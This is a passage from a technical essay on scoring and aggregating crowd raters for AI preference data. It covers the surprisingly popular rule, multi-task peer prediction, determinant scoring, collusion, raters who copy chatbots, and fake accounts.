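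The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. A minority know the capital is Harrisburg and expect most people to get the question wrong. To see why the rule works, suppose 60% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People know these percentages but not which case is true. If both cases seem equally likely at first, yes voters forecast a 78% yes vote and no voters forecast 66%, so the average forecast is 73%. The actual yes vote is only 60%, so "no" gets more votes than forecast and is the surprisingly popular answer.

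Prelec and colleagues show that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always pick the correct answer. They construct two questions that produce identical votes and confidence levels but have different correct answers. With a large group of ideally rational raters who share a common prior, the surprisingly popular rule always picks the answer that the available evidence best supports.

In the medical example, the rule could select the specialist's judgment over the majority's. Suppose the four raters who believe the falsehood forecast that 95% of the panel will call the answer accurate, and the specialist, who knows how persuasive the falsehood is, forecasts 80%. The average forecast is 92%, but only 80% of the panel call the answer accurate, so the rule selects the specialist's judgment. This depends on the specialist knowing that the others will be fooled. If the specialist expected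 the others to spot the falsehood too and forecast 10%, the average would fall to 78%, and the rule would select the majority's judgment.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where they also asked people how confident they were, it made 36% fewer errors than the majority and 24% fewer than votes weighted by confidence.

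The gains varied by subject. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where most forecasts were close to an even split and so gave the rule little information to use. On the art questions, the majority could do worse than its members. When professionals judged a $100,000 work, each had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. This happened because everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

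The rule looks less useful for forecasting. In 2018, Michael Lee and colleagues tried it on American football games. Lehmann treats the study as a test of simply assuring people that honesty pays, and reports that the predictions from people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable were slightly worse than those of media experts. The original paper reported that they were slightly better, but the researchers later corrected it. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues repeated the study in 2020 and found similar results. This is not surprising, because nobody can be certain who will win a future game, even though a minority can be certain of a fact such as the capital of Pennsylvania.

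Raters can also manipulate the rule through their forecasts. Suppose three out of five raters approve an answer and each of the five forecasts 70% approval. Actual approval is 60%, which is lower than forecast, so the rule rejects the answer. If one of the three lowers their forecast to zero, the average forecast falls to 56% and the rule approves the answer. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying raters according to the Bayesian truth serum, which penalises bad forecasts. However, a company that wants its product approved may be willing to cover the loss.

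### How people behave in experiments

The best-known experiment on peer prediction found that it made people less honest. Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), had nearly 2,000 online workers play a Halloween game that lasted 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, every player in a small group secretly received a candy from the same house and reported its kind to a clown. Depending on its type, a house gave out M&M's either 20% or 70% of the time, and gummy bears otherwise. The clown paid each player according to how their report compared with the others'. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the reports after each round.

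The researchers tried four sets of payments. In the last two, they designed the payments to make unanimous claims unstable or unprofitable.

| Payments | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on one claim | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for agreeing on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| Equal for agreeing on either | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
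| Unanimity unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | not an equilibrium | none |
| Unanimity unprofitable | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

When both unanimous claims paid the same, players tended to choose gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Several said afterwards that they had done this deliberately. In the last two versions, players mostly avoided unanimity but did not become honest. When unanimity was unstable, more than half of them made nearly random claims.

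The researchers also paid a separate group 90 cents a round whatever they reported, and two-thirds of those players were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues suggest that the payment tables prompted people to look for a strategy. But this comparison is unfair to peer prediction in some ways. Honesty took no effort, since players only had to report their candy, whereas a rater has to read and think. The players paid by peer prediction also kept the same partners for the whole game, which made coordinating easier, while those on flat pay played alone. The results are therefore a better guide to simple ratings by a fixed team than to difficult ratings by strangers.

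Experiments on the Bayesian truth serum have been more encouraging, but most of them tested the effect of an assurance rather than the formula itself. The formula is hard to follow, so researchers usually just tell participants that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and concludes that it improves accuracy slightly but consistently. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people how much of their earnings they would give away. People who had to donate for real gave 44%. Those who were asked hypothetically said 77%, or 47% when the question came with the truth serum and the assurance that honesty paid. In a similar study by Barrage and Lee (2010), 40% of people voted for a real donation, 81% for a hypothetical one, and 66% for a hypothetical one with the assurance.

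The assurance that honesty pays best could work equally well without the scoring formula. It is also not strictly true, since it holds only if the other participants are honest and share a common prior. Regular raters might eventually notice this and stop believing other instructions too. Weaver and Prelec ran one experiment without the assurance, in which people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. As participants saw their scores after each question, they claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names. This is some evidence that the scores themselves encourage honesty.

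Karger and colleagues returned to rewarding agreement in a 2021 experiment. They asked 1,284 people to make forecasts, and paid some of them for coming close to the predictions of superforecasters. These people were more accurate than those on flat pay. Compared with people paid according to the real outcomes, they were about as accurate, spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources. Lehmann cautions that participants might have assumed that the superforecasters' predictions were close to the truth and much better than their own, which would have given them a stronger reason to be honest. Ordinary participants trying to predict one another might not do as well. The design is closer to an audit by trusted experts, and a developer could use it that way.

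The most direct test of whether such payments encourage effort is a 2022 experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to see a marble drawn from the right box. Some received flat pay, some bet on the right answer, and some bet on how many other participants would choose each box. The researchers explained the payments fully and did not tell anyone that honesty was the best strategy. People who bet on others' choices did the extra work more often than those on flat pay, but less often than those who bet on the right answer.

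## Peer prediction across many tasks

Two raters who read the material give matching answers more often on the same item than on different items, while two who always say yes match equally often in both cases. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used this difference to design payments for raters who judge many items, or tasks. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues describe the scheme in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). The organiser secretly picks one task that both raters did and pays each of them 1 if their answers match. The organiser then compares the first rater's answer to a second task with the second rater's answer to a third, and subtracts 1 if those match.

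Suppose half of a set of summaries are accurate, and two honest raters are each right 80% of the time with independent mistakes. They are both right on 64% of summaries and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Their answers to different summaries match 50% of the time, so each expects a score of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both always say yes, their answers always match, whether on the same summary or different ones, so they score 0. A rater who always says yes while the other is honest also expects 0.

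If the raters are right with probabilities p and q, and a share π of the summaries are accurate, the expected score is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

A rater who is right 60% of the time, paired with one who is right 80% of the time, has an expected score of 0.06. Expected scores also shrink when most tasks have the same answer. If nine in ten summaries are accurate, two raters who are each right 80% of the time can expect only 0.065 each, so the organiser has to pay almost three times as much per point to reward careful work as well as when the answers are evenly split.

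On yes-or-no tasks, if the raters' honest answers are positively correlated, no other pair of strategies earns more than honesty, and the only pair that earns as much is both raters reversing every answer. Uninformative equilibria therefore no longer pay the most, as they can in single-question methods. The method needs only two raters and three tasks, but the raters must not know which task is which.

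### Answers on a scale

With more than two possible answers, raters can sometimes gain by blurring distinctions. Suppose two raters grade chatbot answers as poor, fair or good, and their honest grades for the same answer combine as follows:

| | Second rater: poor | Second rater: fair | Second rater: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: poor | 14% | 11% | 5% |
| First rater: fair | 11% | 12% | 7% |
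| First rater: good | 5% | 7% | 28% |

Two honest raters give matching ratings 54% of the time when they rate the same answer and 34% of the time when they rate different answers, so their score is the difference, 0.20. If both say "poor" whenever they think "poor" or "fair", those rates become 76% and 52%, and the score rises to 0.24.

Real grading scales often fail the condition that makes honesty best under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. The condition is that when one rater gives a grade, a second rater becomes less likely to give each of the other grades. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students in online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

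Their solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than by chance. In the table, "poor" and "fair" now match, because they occur together 11% of the time and chance would give 9%. Honest raters then score 0.24 and neither gain nor lose by merging the two grades, because "poor" and "fair" match the same set of grades. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for honesty to be strictly best, which is that no two answers have the same set of matches. A five-point scale on which each grade matches only itself and its immediate neighbours meets this condition.

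In general, correlated agreement guarantees that no strategy earns a rater more than honest reporting, and that answering without reading earns strictly less. The guarantee assumes the organiser knows in advance which answers tend to occur together. With many tasks, the organiser can instead estimate this from the reports, and raters can then gain at most a little by lying.

### Paying for information

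These scores are examples of a more general idea, which Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck set out in 2019. The organiser can pay raters according to the mutual information between their answers, meaning how much one rater's answers reveal about the other's. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any measure that is zero when the answers are unrelated and never rises when a rater distorts their own answers. The second property makes honesty the best choice, because changing answers, whether by a fixed rule or at random, adds no information about the other rater's answers.

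Correlated agreement fits this description. In the yes-or-no example, each of the two ways to agree occurs 34% of the time, and each of the two ways to disagree occurs 16% of the time. If the answers were unrelated, each of the four would occur 25% of the time. The four gaps of 9 percentage points add up to 36, and half of that is 18 points, or the score of 0.18.

The best-known measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication:

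$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

The two 80% raters share about 0.1 bits per task by this measure, but no payment rule based on a fixed number of tasks can pay exactly this amount on average. Kong (2026) explains in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that the average payment must be a polynomial in the probabilities in the table, because the probability of any sequence of answers is a product of them. Shannon's formula contains a logarithm, so it is not a polynomial. A payment that only approximates it could let raters profit from some lies.

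### Determinant scoring

Kong had already found a measure that avoids this difficulty, and introduced it in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). It uses the determinant of the table of joint answers. For yes-or-no tasks, this is

$$\det U=P(\text{yes, yes})\,P(\text{no, no})-P(\text{yes, no})\,P(\text{no, yes})$$

and the expected payment is proportional to its square. The determinant is zero for unrelated answers and 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09 for the two 80% raters. If a rater distorts their answers, the determinant is multiplied by that of the table describing the distortion, which always lies between −1 and 1. For example, randomly reversing one answer in ten multiplies it by 0.8 and cuts the expected payment by 36%.

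The organiser needs only four yes-or-no tasks, split into two pairs. If each rater gave one yes and one no in a pair, the pair scores 1 if the raters agreed on both tasks and −1 if they disagreed on both. Otherwise it scores 0. The payment is the product of the two scores. The 80% raters average 0.18 on each pair, so the average payment is 0.032.

Determinant scoring doesn't require the organiser to know which answers go together. It also makes honesty a rater's best choice whatever strategy the other rater applies to each task. If the other rater has misread the scale and reverses every answer, an honest rater has an expected score of −0.18 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but still gets the highest possible expected score under determinant scoring. This is dangerous for a developer setting weights, because a saboteur who reverses every answer gets the same determinant score as an honest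 rater. The developer has to check the direction of the correlation separately.

The payments are also very noisy. The 80% raters earn nothing from 92% of four-task batches. Aznag and colleagues reduce the noise by ignoring the order of the tasks. If each rater gives two yeses and two noes, their version pays 8/3 when the raters agree on all four tasks or on none, and charges them 4/3 when they agree on two. It pays nothing for any other set of answers. With both versions scaled to pay the 80% raters an average of 0.13, the standard deviation falls from 1.12 to 0.84, which is still more than six times the average.

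The original guarantee assumed that raters treat every task the same way. A rater who sees a whole batch might instead adjust some answers based on others, for example to avoid rejecting everything. In *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, Frongillo (2026) proves that a rater gains nothing by doing this as long as the other raters treat every task alike. But if two raters both answer yes, no, yes, no without reading, they earn 1 every time, whereas two honest raters who never make mistakes earn an average of 0.25 on balanced tasks. Showing each rater the tasks in a different random order would stop such patterns from lining up.

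### How many tasks are needed

Aznag and colleagues prove that no score based on a fixed set of three or fewer tasks can meet both requirements, unless its average is always zero. The results for correlated agreement are consistent with this, because in that method the organiser already knows which answers go together. With four or five yes-or-no tasks, the only measures that work are the squared determinant and its constant multiples. With six tasks, other measures also work.

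Kong extends the result to longer scales. If both raters choose among n answers, 2n tasks are necessary and sufficient, so a five-point scale needs ten. If one rater uses five stars and the other says only "like" or "dislike", the five-star rater's expected payment is always zero. A rater who never uses one of the answers also has an expected payment of zero, however informative their ratings are. These limits apply to every payment rule that uses a fixed number of tasks and meets the two requirements, not just to rules based on determinants.

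An organiser can use fewer tasks by letting the number vary. One of Aznag and colleagues' methods needs three on average. It normally stops after two, but if neither rater's answer changes between them, it adds tasks until the first rater repeats their answer, and pays more the longer this takes. A rater who notices can earn more by avoiding that answer. Aznag and colleagues also describe a slower method in which the payment doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

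### When a bonus depends on a cutoff

Even under these methods, a cutoff can make honesty the riskier choice. In the simplest version of correlated agreement, which uses two tasks, an honest rater who is 80% accurate scores 1 about 23% of the time, −1 about 5% of the time and 0 otherwise. A rater who says yes to every task always scores 0, which is safer if a negative score means losing the job.

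To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues require stochastic dominance, which means that for every possible cutoff score, honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. A lottery for a fixed prize, like the one proposed for proper scoring rules, achieves this but adds a lot of noise. Sensitivity measures how much the expected score responds to effort, relative to the score's random variation. When raters are scored by plain agreement on 100 tasks, a single lottery reduces sensitivity tenfold. Running a separate lottery for each small batch of tasks recovers some of the lost sensitivity.

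Their enforced agreement mechanism avoids the lottery on yes-or-no tasks. The organiser decides in advance how many yeses to count, say 50 out of 100. If a rater says yes 60 times, the organiser changes ten of those answers to no at random, and then pays for plain agreement. In the balanced example, an honest rater who is 80% accurate and says yes 60 times can expect about 64 matches. The 90 unchanged answers each match 68% of the time, and the ten changed ones match 32% of the time. A rater who always says yes can expect 50 matches. Saying yes more often to follow the majority no longer helps, because the organiser brings the number of yeses back to 50.

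Zhang and colleagues proved that honesty dominates whenever one rater's yes makes another rater's yes more likely. They then simulated raters whose answers followed patterns in real data. Enforced agreement was more sensitive than the other methods with the same guarantee, except when yes and no were almost equally common. In a simulation with 50 raters and 500 tasks, they paid a bonus to raters who scored above a cutoff. Achieving a given level of effort cost the least when the scores came from enforced agreement. They did not test these payments on real raters.

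Enforced agreement can also reward dishonesty if raters are surer of some answers than of others. A rater who would honestly say yes 60 times could change the ten yeses they are least sure of to no, and would score better than if the organiser changed ten at random.

### Scoring rankings

Rankings let raters express finer judgments without having to report them in full. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, score two rankings by going through every pair of items, adding a point if the raters put the pair in the same order and subtracting one if they don't. For M items, this equals

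$$\binom{M}{2}-2d_\tau$$

where the first term is the number of pairs and d_τ, the Kendall tau distance, is the number on which the raters disagree. Two rankings of four chatbot answers that differ on one pair score 6 − 2 = 4. An ordinary preference comparison is the case M = 2.

Rewarding raters simply for agreeing works better for comparisons than for questions such as "Is this answer good?", where it can reward raters for hiding unusual opinions. Before reading two answers in random order, a rater has no reason to expect either to win. If they then prefer A to B, another rater is more likely to prefer A too. Chen and colleagues prove that honest rankings dominate all others when raters are more likely to put items in the right order than the wrong one and apply the same standard to every item. The result holds even if raters differ in accuracy, and it also covers lists of the best few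 items.

In simulations with 25 raters and 30 items, honest rankings had the advantage at every cutoff. The researchers also tried the method on real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where tastes differ and the assumptions may fail. The recorded rankings generally earned more than random ones, but not at every cutoff. The average payment fell steadily as the researchers progressively scrambled one person's ranking, so the score reflected the quality of the report.

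Raters could still agree to submit the same ranking every time. For four answers, this earns them the full 6 points, while honest raters average about 2.2 if they each put 80% of pairs in the right order and make independent mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater, so that raters can't use shared labels to coordinate. Raters could still coordinate by ranking on something they can all see, such as length.

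### From scores to weights

A developer can use peer scores to choose whom to listen to as well as whom to pay. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, scored forecasters in five ways, including correlated agreement and determinant scoring, without using outcomes. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the people with the highest peer scores, and in some versions they then moved the average away from 50%. They selected ten people or a tenth of all forecasters in the dataset, whichever was larger.

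Wang and colleagues tested this on 14 datasets, each with 50 to 122 yes-or-no questions and 20 to 3,086 people. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, three from another forecasting competition and seven from research on surprisingly popular answers. The majority was right 86 to 96% of the time in the forecasting competitions but only 58 to 76% of the time in the other seven datasets. They report a significant and consistent improvement in accuracy over simple averaging and three more elaborate methods. The five peer scores performed about equally well, which suggests that excluding weak forecasters matters more than ranking the good ones precisely.

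Selection concentrates influence in fewer raters. Keeping ten from a panel of 20 halves the effective number of raters, and in the largest dataset no more than about a tenth of the forecasters counted toward the result on any question. Wang and colleagues also tried graded weights, which did about as well as selection once tuned.

Using the scores directly as weights can give the wrong proportions. In the panel of one 80% rater and four 60% raters, the strong rater's average peer score on balanced tasks is 0.06 and each weaker rater's is 0.03. These weights produce a tie whenever the strong rater and one weaker rater disagree with the other three. The strong rater's side should win, because the correct log-odds weight for the strong rater is 3.4 times that of a weaker rater, not twice.

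With at least three raters, the developer can do better by working back from the scores to accuracies. If s_ij is the score that raters i and j earn together on balanced yes-or-no tasks, then

$$(2p_i-1)^2=\frac{2\,s_{ij}\,s_{ik}}{s_{jk}}$$

For the strong rater and any two weaker ones, this gives 2 × 0.06 × 0.06 / 0.02 = 0.36, which implies an accuracy of 80%. The developer can then use the log-odds formula. But 0.02 is a very small score to measure. On 100 shared tasks, the standard error of an agreement rate is about 0.05, so the estimate could easily be useless.

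The forecasting results also don't show that raters would stay honest if peer scores determined their weights. Wang and colleagues designed their method to combine forecasts that people had already made, and their theorems assume honest reports. Shnayder and colleagues exclude raters who care about the result, such as someone who wants to send customers to a particular restaurant. Even a rater who wants influence for its own sake might not be honest. The Weighted-Score Update encourages honesty partly because raters can't change one another's losses, but with peer scores, each report also affects the scores of the raters it is compared with.

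### Similar tasks, similar raters and independent errors

Most of these guarantees assume that tasks are interchangeable until someone reads them, but preference datasets usually mix many kinds of task. Suppose half the tasks are summaries, 90% of them good, and half are poems, 10% of them good. Raters who approve every summary and reject every poem without reading agree on every task and match half the time across different tasks. They score 0.5, while honest raters who are right 80% of the time score 0.18. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) gives another example in which correlated agreement fails because the tasks differ. Comparing summaries only with summaries and poems only with poems reduces the lazy raters' score to zero, but it also reduces the honest raters' score to 0.065. The organiser would also have to separate tasks by every feature that raters could use as a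 shortcut.

Correlated agreement also assumes that answers are correlated in the same way for every pair of raters. If half the raters prefer detailed answers and the other half prefer brief ones, a careful rater might score 0.18 when paired with someone from their own group and −0.18 when paired with someone from the other. Averaged over random pairings, careful raters would then score no higher than raters who guess.

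Finally, raters' mistakes have to be independent, and in the example of the 100 medical answers they are not. Four raters believe the same 20 falsehoods and a specialist gets everything right. If half of the other 80 answers are accurate, the specialist's average score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is 0.32, and each of the other four raters averages 0.44. A developer who used these scores as weights would give the specialist the least influence. Raters who copy the same chatbot benefit in the same way, without having to read the answers.

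## Collusion, fake accounts and raters who copy the same AI

Two raters who copy the same chatbot give the same answer to every task. If the chatbot says yes half the time, their answers to different tasks match half the time, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time score only 0.18. Raters can also score well by sharing a signal unrelated to quality. If they approved a summary whenever it had an even number of words, they would also score about 0.5.

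The guarantee that honesty is a rater's best strategy doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each rater's answers depend only on that rater's own impressions. Such guarantees usually apply only to a rater acting alone, so even a strategyproof method such as the median can reward raters who lie together.

Copying a poor source doesn't pay if everyone else is honest. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, a copier paired with an honest rater scores 0.06. But copying pays better as it spreads. If a share s of a large crowd copies and the organiser pairs raters at random, the expected scores are

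$$\text{copier: } 0.5s+0.06(1-s)\qquad\qquad\text{honest rater: } 0.06s+0.18(1-s)$$

Raters earn more by copying than by rating honestly once s passes 21%. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, even the first rater to copy it earns as much as an honest one, without doing the work.

### How a small group can capture inferred weights

Weights based on agreement have the same weakness. Suppose ten honest raters are each right 80% of the time, and a few others all copy a source that is no better than a coin toss. In the simple version of the Dawid-Skene model, with one accuracy per rater and plenty of questions, three copiers are enough to make the best fit one in which the copied answers are true and the honest raters are guessing. The correct explanation fits worse because it requires three guessers to agree on every question, which is extremely unlikely under the model.

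The EM algorithm would still give the honest raters more weight here, but only because it starts from the majority vote and stops before it reaches the better-fitting explanation. With six copiers, it converges on the copied answers and its accuracy falls to 50%. An equal vote among the same 16 raters would be right about 76% of the time.

Careless colluders are easier to beat. *Rating through Voting* (Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic, 2012) weights raters by how often they vote for options that other trusted raters support. In its simulation, 60 raters chose among eight options in each of seven votes. Forty-five colluders voted at random in the first six votes and together in the seventh. The 15 honest raters had agreed with one another much more often, so their choice won the seventh vote.

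Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic write that colluders could still win either by voting with the community for a long time before the attack or by manipulating every vote. The first method seemed unlikely on a large website in 2012 because it would take so much honest-looking work. A language model can now do much of that work at almost no cost.

### Why reports alone cannot identify the honest raters

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that dishonest raters who manipulate all their votes can defeat any method that uses only the votes. Suppose 120 raters judge 1,000 chatbot answers, 300 of which are good, and only 40 of the raters are honest. The other 80 form two groups of 40. Each group invents its own list of 300 "good" answers and votes as honest raters would if that list were true, with occasional mistakes, so the votes alone can't show which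 of the three groups is honest.

The organiser now sees three groups of the same size, whose members agree with one another equally often and approve the same number of answers. The colluders don't have to read the answers to achieve this. The groups differ only in which answers they favour, so no formula based on the reports can identify the honest group, however many reports are collected.

If an organiser knew that most raters were honest, they could rule out the smaller groups. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore state the problem for cases where the share of reliable raters, α, is less than one half.

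### Checking each group against a few trusted ratings

Their remedy is for the organiser to judge some of the items too:

1. Give each rater a random selection of items.
2. Estimate which items each rater would place in the top share β, including items that the rater hasn't seen. Two raters may have no items in common, so the algorithm can't simply compare them in pairs. It looks for a complete table that fits the ratings and contains few distinct patterns.
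3. Once all the ratings are in, judge a small random sample of items.
4. Find the share α of raters whose estimated lists best match those judgments, and combine their lists.

Every rater's list has the same maximum length. Otherwise, if only a tenth of the items were good, a spammer could gain extra influence by praising half of them. The organiser's judgments come last so that colluders can't adapt to them.

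The number of trusted ratings needed doesn't grow with the crowd because the number of groups to check doesn't grow either. If a quarter of the raters are honest, at most four separate groups can be that large, whether the crowd has 100 members or a million. Suppose half the items are good, the honest group's combined list is right on about 90% of the items, and each of three false lists is right on about half. Twenty trusted ratings would then identify the honest group more than 99% of the time.

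The formal result has a similar form. With as many items as raters, and an acceptable loss of average quality ε on a scale from 0 to 1, the required numbers are of the order of

$$\text{ratings per rater: }\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}\qquad\qquad\text{trusted ratings: }\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Neither formula contains the number of raters, but the first can give a very large result. If half the raters are reliable, half the items are good and ε is 0.1, the first formula gives 160,000 ratings per rater and the second gives about 740 trusted ratings. These figures omit the theorem's unspecified constants. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number of ratings per rater is probably higher than necessary, while the number of trusted ratings is close to the minimum. The theorem shows that the approach can work in principle, but a developer couldn't use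 it to plan a real project.

The unreliable raters can do anything, even collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The reliable raters may be harsh or lenient, but their mistakes must be independent and they must broadly agree with the organiser about which items are better. If raters split into those who like detail and those who like brevity, the trusted ratings will select the group that shares the organiser's taste. This matters less on questions of fact. In the example of the 100 medical answers, a trusted judge who recognised the falsehoods would side with the specialist against the other four raters.

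### How many paid raters use AI

Raters who independently ask the same chatbot produce the same pattern of votes as raters who collude. Recent estimates of how many raters use chatbots this way vary widely.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two websites in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk for both copying the survey's text and pasting in outside text, for pasting something into every written answer, or for admitting they used AI. In a study funded by Prolific, the company's software flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The first Mechanical Turk figure is about five times the second, partly because Xu and Malkin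 looked for people pasting in text, while Prolific mainly looked for chatbots that complete whole surveys. Prolific also has a financial interest in the result, and outside researchers can't test its software.

Professional raters use AI too. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for it, but gives no rate. According to internal documents obtained by Inc. and described by Futurism, contributors to a Scale AI project to train Google's systems in 2023 and 2024 flooded it with spam, some of it written by GPT models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had noticed AI-generated ones. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts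 of it.

None of these figures measures copying in preference labels. Reviewers of OpenAI's contractors look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and very fast work, but when a rater only clicks "answer A", they can check only the speed. Copying may also be less common when raters only have to click. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of the suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although all the chatbots that the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

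Simple precautions have mixed results. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 people on Prolific whom they asked not to use AI, but they had flagged only four of 50 for suspected AI use without the request. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk appeared to reduce AI use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

### Rewarding agreement that AI cannot explain

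An organiser can ask a chatbot the same questions and give raters credit only for agreement that the chatbot's answers don't explain. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) does this by adapting correlated agreement so that it compares a task only with other tasks to which the organiser's chatbot gave the same answer.

Suppose two raters copy exactly what the organiser's chatbot says. On tasks where it said yes, both always say yes, so their answers match as often across tasks as on the same task, and they score 0. If the true answers are balanced, the chatbot has accuracy a, and honest raters have accuracies p and q and make mistakes independently of it, the honest raters' expected score is

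$$2a(1-a)(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

For two raters who are right 80% of the time, this gives 0.173 if the chatbot is right 60% of the time, 0.115 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.034 at 95%. The method becomes less useful as the chatbot improves. When the chatbot is nearly always right, honest raters can add little information and score only slightly more than copiers.

Chatbots also don't always give the same answer twice. If a chatbot departs from its usual answer 5% of the time, two raters who run it separately score 0.077. At 10%, they score 0.115, the same as honest raters when the chatbot is 80% accurate.

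Zhang and colleagues tested how well the organiser's labels screen out AI agreement, using five models, including GPT-4 and Mistral-7B. The two datasets were 3,459 social media comments that workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic, and the MultiPref preference data. Separate runs of the same model still agreed more than chance would predict after the researchers adjusted for a third run. But when the organiser and the copiers used the same model, human raters agreed with one another more than with the copiers. On the preference data, GPT-4 initially agreed with human raters more than two experts agreed with each other, and the adjustment reversed this. When the organiser used a different model from the copiers, much of the AI agreement often remained.

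They then replaced some raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or mostly gave the dataset's most common label. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure in brackets is the level each method exceeded in 90% of trials.

| Labels | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Adjusted for GPT-4 |
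|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The adjusted method beat ordinary correlated agreement by a large margin for preferences, which is encouraging for preference training, but only slightly for other labels. The test favoured the method because the organiser used the same model as the copiers. An organiser who doesn't know which model raters are using can calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest. With AI labels for only half the tasks, the method still beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly every case. Older methods such as Dawid-Skene work well when the cheaters are few or each uses a different model.

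The guarantee covers raters who do some tasks honestly and copy or guess on the rest, but not raters who read every task and then blend their own view with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two raters earn more than honest ones because each says no only if their own answer and the chatbot's are both no. They think catching such strategies may require checking many answers against the truth. The method also doesn't correct for a shared source other than AI. The raters who count words would still score about 0.5, because the chatbot's answers don't predict theirs.

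### Fake accounts

One person can imitate a group of colluding raters by running enough accounts. If 100 honest raters split 60 to 40 on a question and every account's vote counts equally, 21 fake accounts voting with the minority can reverse the result. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, someone who adds 37 accounts to the same crowd, picks a random answer for each task and submits it from all 37 earns slightly more per account than the honest raters do.

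Weights offer little protection if new accounts start with a positive weight. Under the additive rule that Beskorovainyi tested, newcomers start at 1 and nobody can exceed 2, so two new accounts have at least as much influence as any expert. Multiplicative weights can be worse because they only fall. With a step size of 0.1, a rater who incurs a loss of 0.2 per question has a weight of 0.13 after 100 questions. If newcomers still start at 1, that rater can get seven and a half times as much influence by opening a new account.

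The Weighted-Score Update doesn't reward people for splitting an existing share among several accounts. Ten accounts that divide one share and give identical reports together gain and lose exactly what a single account would. The danger comes from any unearned share that the developer gives newcomers.

Fake accounts can also produce good records by luck. One person with 1,024 accounts can answer ten yes-or-no gold questions in every possible way, so one account will get them all right. The effective number of raters doesn't reveal fake accounts, because 100 accounts with equal weights count as 100 raters even if one person runs them all.

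Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful reputation system can be fully Sybil-proof if it treats all accounts alike and bases reputations only on the pattern of who rated whom. An attacker can copy the whole community with fake accounts, and the copy of the most respected member must then have the same reputation as the original. As with the invented lists of good answers, the organiser has to rely on something outside the reports, such as trusted accounts, known answers or verified identities.

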